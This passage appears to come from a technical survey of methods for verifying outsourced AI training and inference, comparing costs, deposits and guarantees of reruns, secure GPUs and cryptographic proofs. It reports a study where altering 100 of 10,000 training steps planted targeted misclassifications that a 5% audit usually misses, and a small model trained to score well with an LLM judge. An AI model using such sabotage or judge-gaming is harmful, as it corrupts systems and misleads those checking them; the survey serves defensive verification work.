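5. honest nodes that the check wrongly excludes

The first three add up. If the unchecked work costs 1, then

total cost = 1 + a + n × r × c + s

where a is the nodes' extra work, n is the number of verifiers, r is the share of the work that each one rechecks, c is the cost of rechecking relative to the original work, and s is storage and traffic.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for most of these items. In this system, a hired provider fine-tunes a model, saves a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and commits to each one. A lottery picks some of the 2,000-step blocks, and a committee of five replays them. The committee compares gradients and accepts small differences, within limits set from honest runs on ten types of GPU, so the provider doesn't need reproducible software. The cost figures are for a modelled run of a million steps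 that trains 25 million weights of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Su and colleagues report an overhead of 14.3% when 5% of blocks are checked. But the overhead should be about 25%, because the committee's five members each replay 5% of the run. The paper's prices also support the higher figure, since they put the committee's work at $6.20 and imply that the whole training job costs about $24. Storage falls from 100 terabytes with a checkpoint at every step to 50 gigabytes.

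The limits rejected at most 1.1% of honest blocks when the researchers reused them on a different dataset. The committee checks 25 blocks, and one rejected block fails the whole job. If blocks fail independently, an honest provider would lose its pay and deposit on about 24% of jobs at this worst-case rate, and on 1.4% at the average rate of 0.055%.

The table compares the main methods on the same terms:

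| Method | Added cost | Whom the verifier must trust | Delay | Largest test | Basis of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | | | | | |
| Two full copies and a referee, same chips | 103–116% | one honest node | until both copies finish | 7 billion parameters, without disputes | calculated from a measured slowdown |
| Five verifiers rerun 5% (Su and colleagues) | 14% reported, about 25% by its prices | most of the committee | after the run | 4 billion, with 25 million trained | measured, then scaled up |
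| Loss tests, as in Covenant-72B | about 1% | the validator | one round | 72 billion | rough estimate |
| Watching messages between slices (SENTINEL) | about 3% | the verifiers and most nodes on each slice | a few steps | 4 billion, simulated | estimate from rental prices |
| Secure processor rechecks 10% (Ge and colleagues) | 4–15% | the chip maker | end of the run | a few hundred million | measured |
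| Sampled proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 2–10%, trainer's side only | cryptography and a device on the cables | after each challenge | not built | mostly estimated |
| **Answers** | | | | | |
| Rerunning 1% with a shared seed | 0.2–0.3% | a verifier with the weights | after the answer | 30 billion | calculated from measured speeds |
| Secure GPU | 1–8% | the chip maker and whoever guards the machine | almost none | one machine | measured |
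| Proof of every answer | 41–72 times the cost of processing the same text | cryptography | seconds to minutes | 400 billion | measured |

The methods check different things, so a lower percentage doesn't make one a better choice. Loss tests, at 1%, find useless contributions but would probably miss a backdoor.

### How large a deposit has to be

Rechecking a sample takes less computation than rechecking everything, but it relies on a penalty to deter cheating. As before, let g be the gain from cheating, p the chance of detection and D the deposit. The expected profit from cheating, (1 − p) × g − p × D, is negative when p × D > (1 − p) × g. If p is 1% and g is $1, the deposit must exceed 0.99 × $1 / 0.01 = $99.

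Honest nodes can lose their deposits too. Su and colleagues include this risk by comparing the expected profits of an honest provider and a dishonest one. Let η be the chance that the check rejects honest work, R the payment for the job, and V whatever the cheat is worth to the provider beyond the cost it saves. Honesty pays better when

(p − η) × (R + D) > saved cost + (1 − p) × V

If η is as large as p, no deposit works, because an honest provider is as likely to lose it as a dishonest one.

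For the $24 training job, Su and colleagues give a required deposit of $493 if 5% of blocks are checked and $2,436 if 1% are. These figures seem to leave out false rejections. With the 0.5% false rejection rate that the paper recommends assuming, the formula gives a deposit of about $4,840 when 1% of blocks are checked.

Yet even the lower figures are much higher than needed to deter a provider that only wants to save money, because they combine the gain from skipping the whole job with the chance of catching a single false block. A provider that skips all 500 blocks is certain to be caught. Skipping a single block saves about five cents, and at a 1% checking rate, a $5 deposit is enough to make that unprofitable.

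### Why a deposit doesn't stop a saboteur

For a saboteur, V matters more than the saved cost, and nobody knows V in advance. If a backdoor is worth $1 million to someone and the chance of catching it is 1%, the deposit must exceed $99 million to deter them, which would keep out nearly every honest participant. Raising the chance of detection to 99% reduces the deposit to about $10,100, but if the sabotage takes only one step, the verifier has to recheck 99% of the steps.

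Su and colleagues show that a saboteur may need to change only a small part of a training run. They picked ten images that a classifier labelled correctly and tried to make it mislabel each one by manipulating 100 of 10,000 training steps per image. All ten attempts succeeded, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. When the researchers limited the manipulation to what their check would accept, similar attacks failed every time. But the check covers only the blocks the committee opens, so if the 100 steps fall in one block, a 5% audit misses them 19 times in 20.

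*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) studies dishonest nodes that want the network to accept their work, usually because it pays for accepted results. Suppose the correct result is 10 and rounding can put an honest node off by up to 1. An honest node reports 10.5 and a dishonest one reports 14. Two honest reports can't differ by more than 2, so a strict collector rejects the pair and gets no result. A more tolerant collector accepts the pair and uses the midpoint, 12.25.

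The collector announces its limit first, and the cheat then chooses the false value that suits it best. In one example, the collector values each outcome at 25 times the chance of acceptance minus the average squared error:

| Largest difference accepted | Chance of acceptance | Average squared error | Value to the collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 2.10 | 7.2 |
| 6.75 | 81% | 10.07 | 10.1 |

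The tolerant rule does better because the cheat also loses when the collector rejects the reports, so it distorts its reports less. Adding more dishonest nodes doesn't help the cheat, since the midpoint depends only on the highest and lowest reports. This is useful in an open network, where one person can register many nodes.

But the typical error under the tolerant rule is about 3.2, three times the largest honest error. The result also depends on what each side wants. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues find that, with other preferences, the collector's best rule accepts only 21% of the time. And the theory assumes that the cheat always prefers acceptance, but someone who wants to stop the network can send extreme values so that the collector rejects everything.

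### Budget 1: a chat answer from an unknown node

Suppose a user buys a 500-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives prices of $0.90 per million tokens for this model and $0.10 for the 8-billion-parameter version. At these prices, the answer costs $0.00045, and a node that secretly uses the smaller model saves about $0.0004.

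| Check | Cost per answer |
|---|---|
| Rerunning 1% of answers | about $0.000001 |
| Secure GPU, at 4–8% | $0.00002–0.00004 |
| Rerunning every answer | $0.00009–0.00015 |
| Recording each check on a blockchain, at VeriLLM's fee | $0.004 |
| Proving every answer, at Sable's $16 per million tokens | $0.008 |

The rerun figures assume a verifier processes text three to five times as fast as a node generates it. The proof figure assumes the price for a 32-billion-parameter model applies here. It counts only the answer's tokens, and even so, a proof costs 18 times as much as the answer.

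At a 1% checking rate, the deposit needs to exceed only $0.04 per answer. A node that always uses the small model produces about 100 answers before its first check, by which point it has saved four cents. The verifier may need several answers to detect a subtler change, such as quantisation, but the amounts are still tiny. Random reruns are the obvious choice if someone other than the node has the weights. If the model is secret, the cheapest alternative is a secure GPU in a guarded building.

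Scoring the quality of answers with a small judging model would also take little compute, but the scores don't show which model wrote the answers. Chan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama to score well with such a judge. It scored 0.89, against 0.91 for the large model, while human raters gave the two models 0.52 and 0.88.

### Budget 2: an open run with 72 billion parameters

A run like Covenant-72B takes about 4.75 × 10²³ operations. If H100s average 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is 330,000 chip-hours. This budget assumes a rent of $2.50 an hour, the same rate that Solberg's 2026 proving times and prices imply for a single GPU. The run then costs $825,000. Rents vary, and each extra dollar an hour adds $330,000.

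Estimates for a larger model give a similar result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a cost of $60–120 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At the same cost per operation, the 72-billion-parameter run would cost $0.75–1.5 million. The contributors' actual cost was probably higher than $825,000, because they did about 44% more work than the network used.

| Check | Extra cost |
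|---|---|
| Loss tests on a few contributions per round | about $11,000 |
| One verifier reruns 5%, same chips | $55,000–112,000 |
| Five verifiers each rerun 5% with a tolerance | about $206,000 |
| Full duplication, same chips | $850,000–960,000 |
| Full duplication on mixed chips, with OPEN-1B's slowdown | $7.8–10.4 million |

These figures leave out storage, traffic and staff. The starting weights alone take up 144 gigabytes per round in 16-bit numbers, so keeping them for all 6,190 rounds would require about 890 terabytes. A verifier can avoid most of that storage by checking soon after each round. But a rerun on similar hardware takes another 20 minutes. The network must either wait for the result before averaging the contribution, which roughly doubles the length of the run, or average it immediately and be ready to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

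The network used about 105,000 contributions, each worth roughly $8 of computing. With 5% of them checked, a deposit of about $150 makes faking one unprofitable. If the check wrongly rejected 0.5% of the honest work it examined, it would penalise about 26 honest contributions during the run. Checking 5% is enough when the main concern is unearned pay. Guarding against a backdoor requires more reruns, and the budget should also cover testing the finished model.

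### Budget 3: a $100 million run under an agreement

Suppose two governments agree to limit large training runs, and one wants to check a $100 million run by the other's leading company. Repeating the full run would cost about $100 million more, plus $3–16 million for using deterministic software in both runs. The company would also have to give its weights and data to whoever repeats the run.

A proof of the entire computation would be far beyond any budget. With the 500,000-fold overhead that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite from Baker and colleagues, it would cost

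$100 million × 500,000 = $50 trillion

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their sampled proofs would add only $2–10 million, but the estimate excludes the auditor's cable devices, staff and inspections. They say that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years, compared with about three for their own system. Ansari also judges that cryptographic proof of training still needs research and development.

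Rerunning a sample needs less new technology. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system in which devices on the network cables collect evidence and inspectors check random samples of it on computers with no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs are the backup, in case they mature. Rerunning 1% of the $100 million run would cost about $1 million in computing, plus $1.6–8.2 million to make the original run deterministic. The sealed facility and cable devices would cost extra.

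Secure hardware can't yet do this job alone. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that current versions are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

A deposit would do little to deter a government that thinks breaking the agreement would give it a decisive advantage. The other government has to decide how large a violation it must detect, since a 1% sample will usually miss a single false step.

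### Strong, fast and cheap: can a network have all three?

Chan and colleagues at DGrid AI, a decentralised AI company, argue that a decentralised network can have at most two of three things: cryptographic certainty that an answer is correct, a delay of under a second, and negligible cost. They call this the Verifiability Trilemma and present their own system as a way around it.

In that system, a node runs the model on a secure GPU and returns a signed answer in about half a second. A smart contract then requires a zero-knowledge proof for a random 1% of answers. Anyone may also recompute an answer and dispute it during a waiting period, typically seven days in systems of this kind.

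This spreads the three goals over time. When the user reads the answer, only the chip's signature supports it, and the stronger checks come later, if at all. That is fine for a chat, but an irreversible trade would have to wait for the stronger checks.

The reported figures are also too low by the paper's own formulas. Chan and colleagues give a cost of $0.07 per query and an average delay of 0.8 seconds, but 1% of answers need a proof. They put the fee for checking a proof on Ethereum at $45, which adds $0.45 per query and brings the total to about $0.52. They put proving time at over 1,200 seconds, which raises the average delay to at least 12 seconds. Their tests only simulated the secure GPUs. The $0.07 also leaves out payment for the people who rerun answers, although the security argument depends on them to catch almost every false one.

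Nobody has shown that the trilemma is unavoidable, and proofs have become much faster since Chan and colleagues wrote. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists a company's claim, from a blog post without peer review, that it can prove answers from a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model at 53 tokens per second on one H100. If it's true, proving a 500-token answer takes about nine seconds, and at $2.50 per GPU-hour, proving costs around $13 per million tokens. The delay is tolerable for many uses, but the price is still high for ordinary chat. No documented system yet meets all three goals as Chan and colleagues define them, though the gap in speed is closing faster than the gap in cost.

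### Stronger checks for riskier tasks

A network can spend more on checking where more is at stake. Chan and colleagues suggest relying on the secure GPU alone for a query worth $0.01 and always requiring a proof for an automated trade worth $1,000. *AZR* (2026), which also proposes matching checks to risk, gives the example of a software agent that relies on a model's answer for a six-figure financial decision.

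The deposit condition shows how often to check. Solving it for p gives

p > g / (g + D)

With a deposit of $1,000:

| Gain from one false answer | Minimum chance of detection |
|---|---|
| $0.0004 | 0.00004% |
| $1 | 0.1% |
| $100 | 9% |
| $1,000 | 50% |
| $100,000 | 99% |

The gain from cheating is hard to estimate. A question about a company's earnings may look like ordinary chat to the network even if the answer will trigger a large trade. The user should therefore be able to pay for a stronger check, and the node should have to commit to its answer before the choice of check is revealed.

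Networks can also start with a weak check and use a stronger one if something looks wrong. In Verde, for example, a referee steps in only when two nodes disagree. Anchuri and colleagues describe a similar version of their lightweight check, in which the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's size. The design by Ge and colleagues can check more often when the data is sensitive, but this slows training.

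### Choosing a method

A verifier can narrow the choice in four steps:

1. **Claim.** Decide exactly what needs checking. If the question is whether a model behaves acceptably or whether someone is hiding a run, none of the methods in the first table can answer it. The verifier needs behavioural tests for the first question, and purchase records, inspections and informants for the second.
2. **Adversary.** Decide what a cheat would want. Random checks and a deposit work against someone who wants to save money. Against a saboteur, the verifier has to check every step that could do the damage.
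3. **Delay.** Decide how long the result can wait and whether anyone could reverse its effects. If they could, checking afterwards is enough.
4. **Method.** Rule out methods that need someone to see secret weights or data, or that rely on people the verifier doesn't trust. Then choose the cheapest one left. If it's still too expensive, settle for a weaker claim, such as "at least 99% of the steps were correct".

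These are the likely results for some common cases:

| Claim | Adversary | Acceptable delay | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right model answered | a node saving money | minutes | rerun a random sample, with a small deposit |
| The right model answered | a node saving money | under a second | secure GPU in a guarded building |
| The right model answered before a large payment | someone who profits from a false answer | minutes | proof of that answer, or several independent nodes and a referee |
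| Contributors did their training steps | owners who want unearned pay | one round or more | loss tests, 5% reruns and a deposit |
| Nobody altered any training step | a saboteur | the length of the run | full duplication by independent owners |
| A secret run stayed within an agreed limit | a government | weeks or months | committed records and sampled reruns in a sealed facility |
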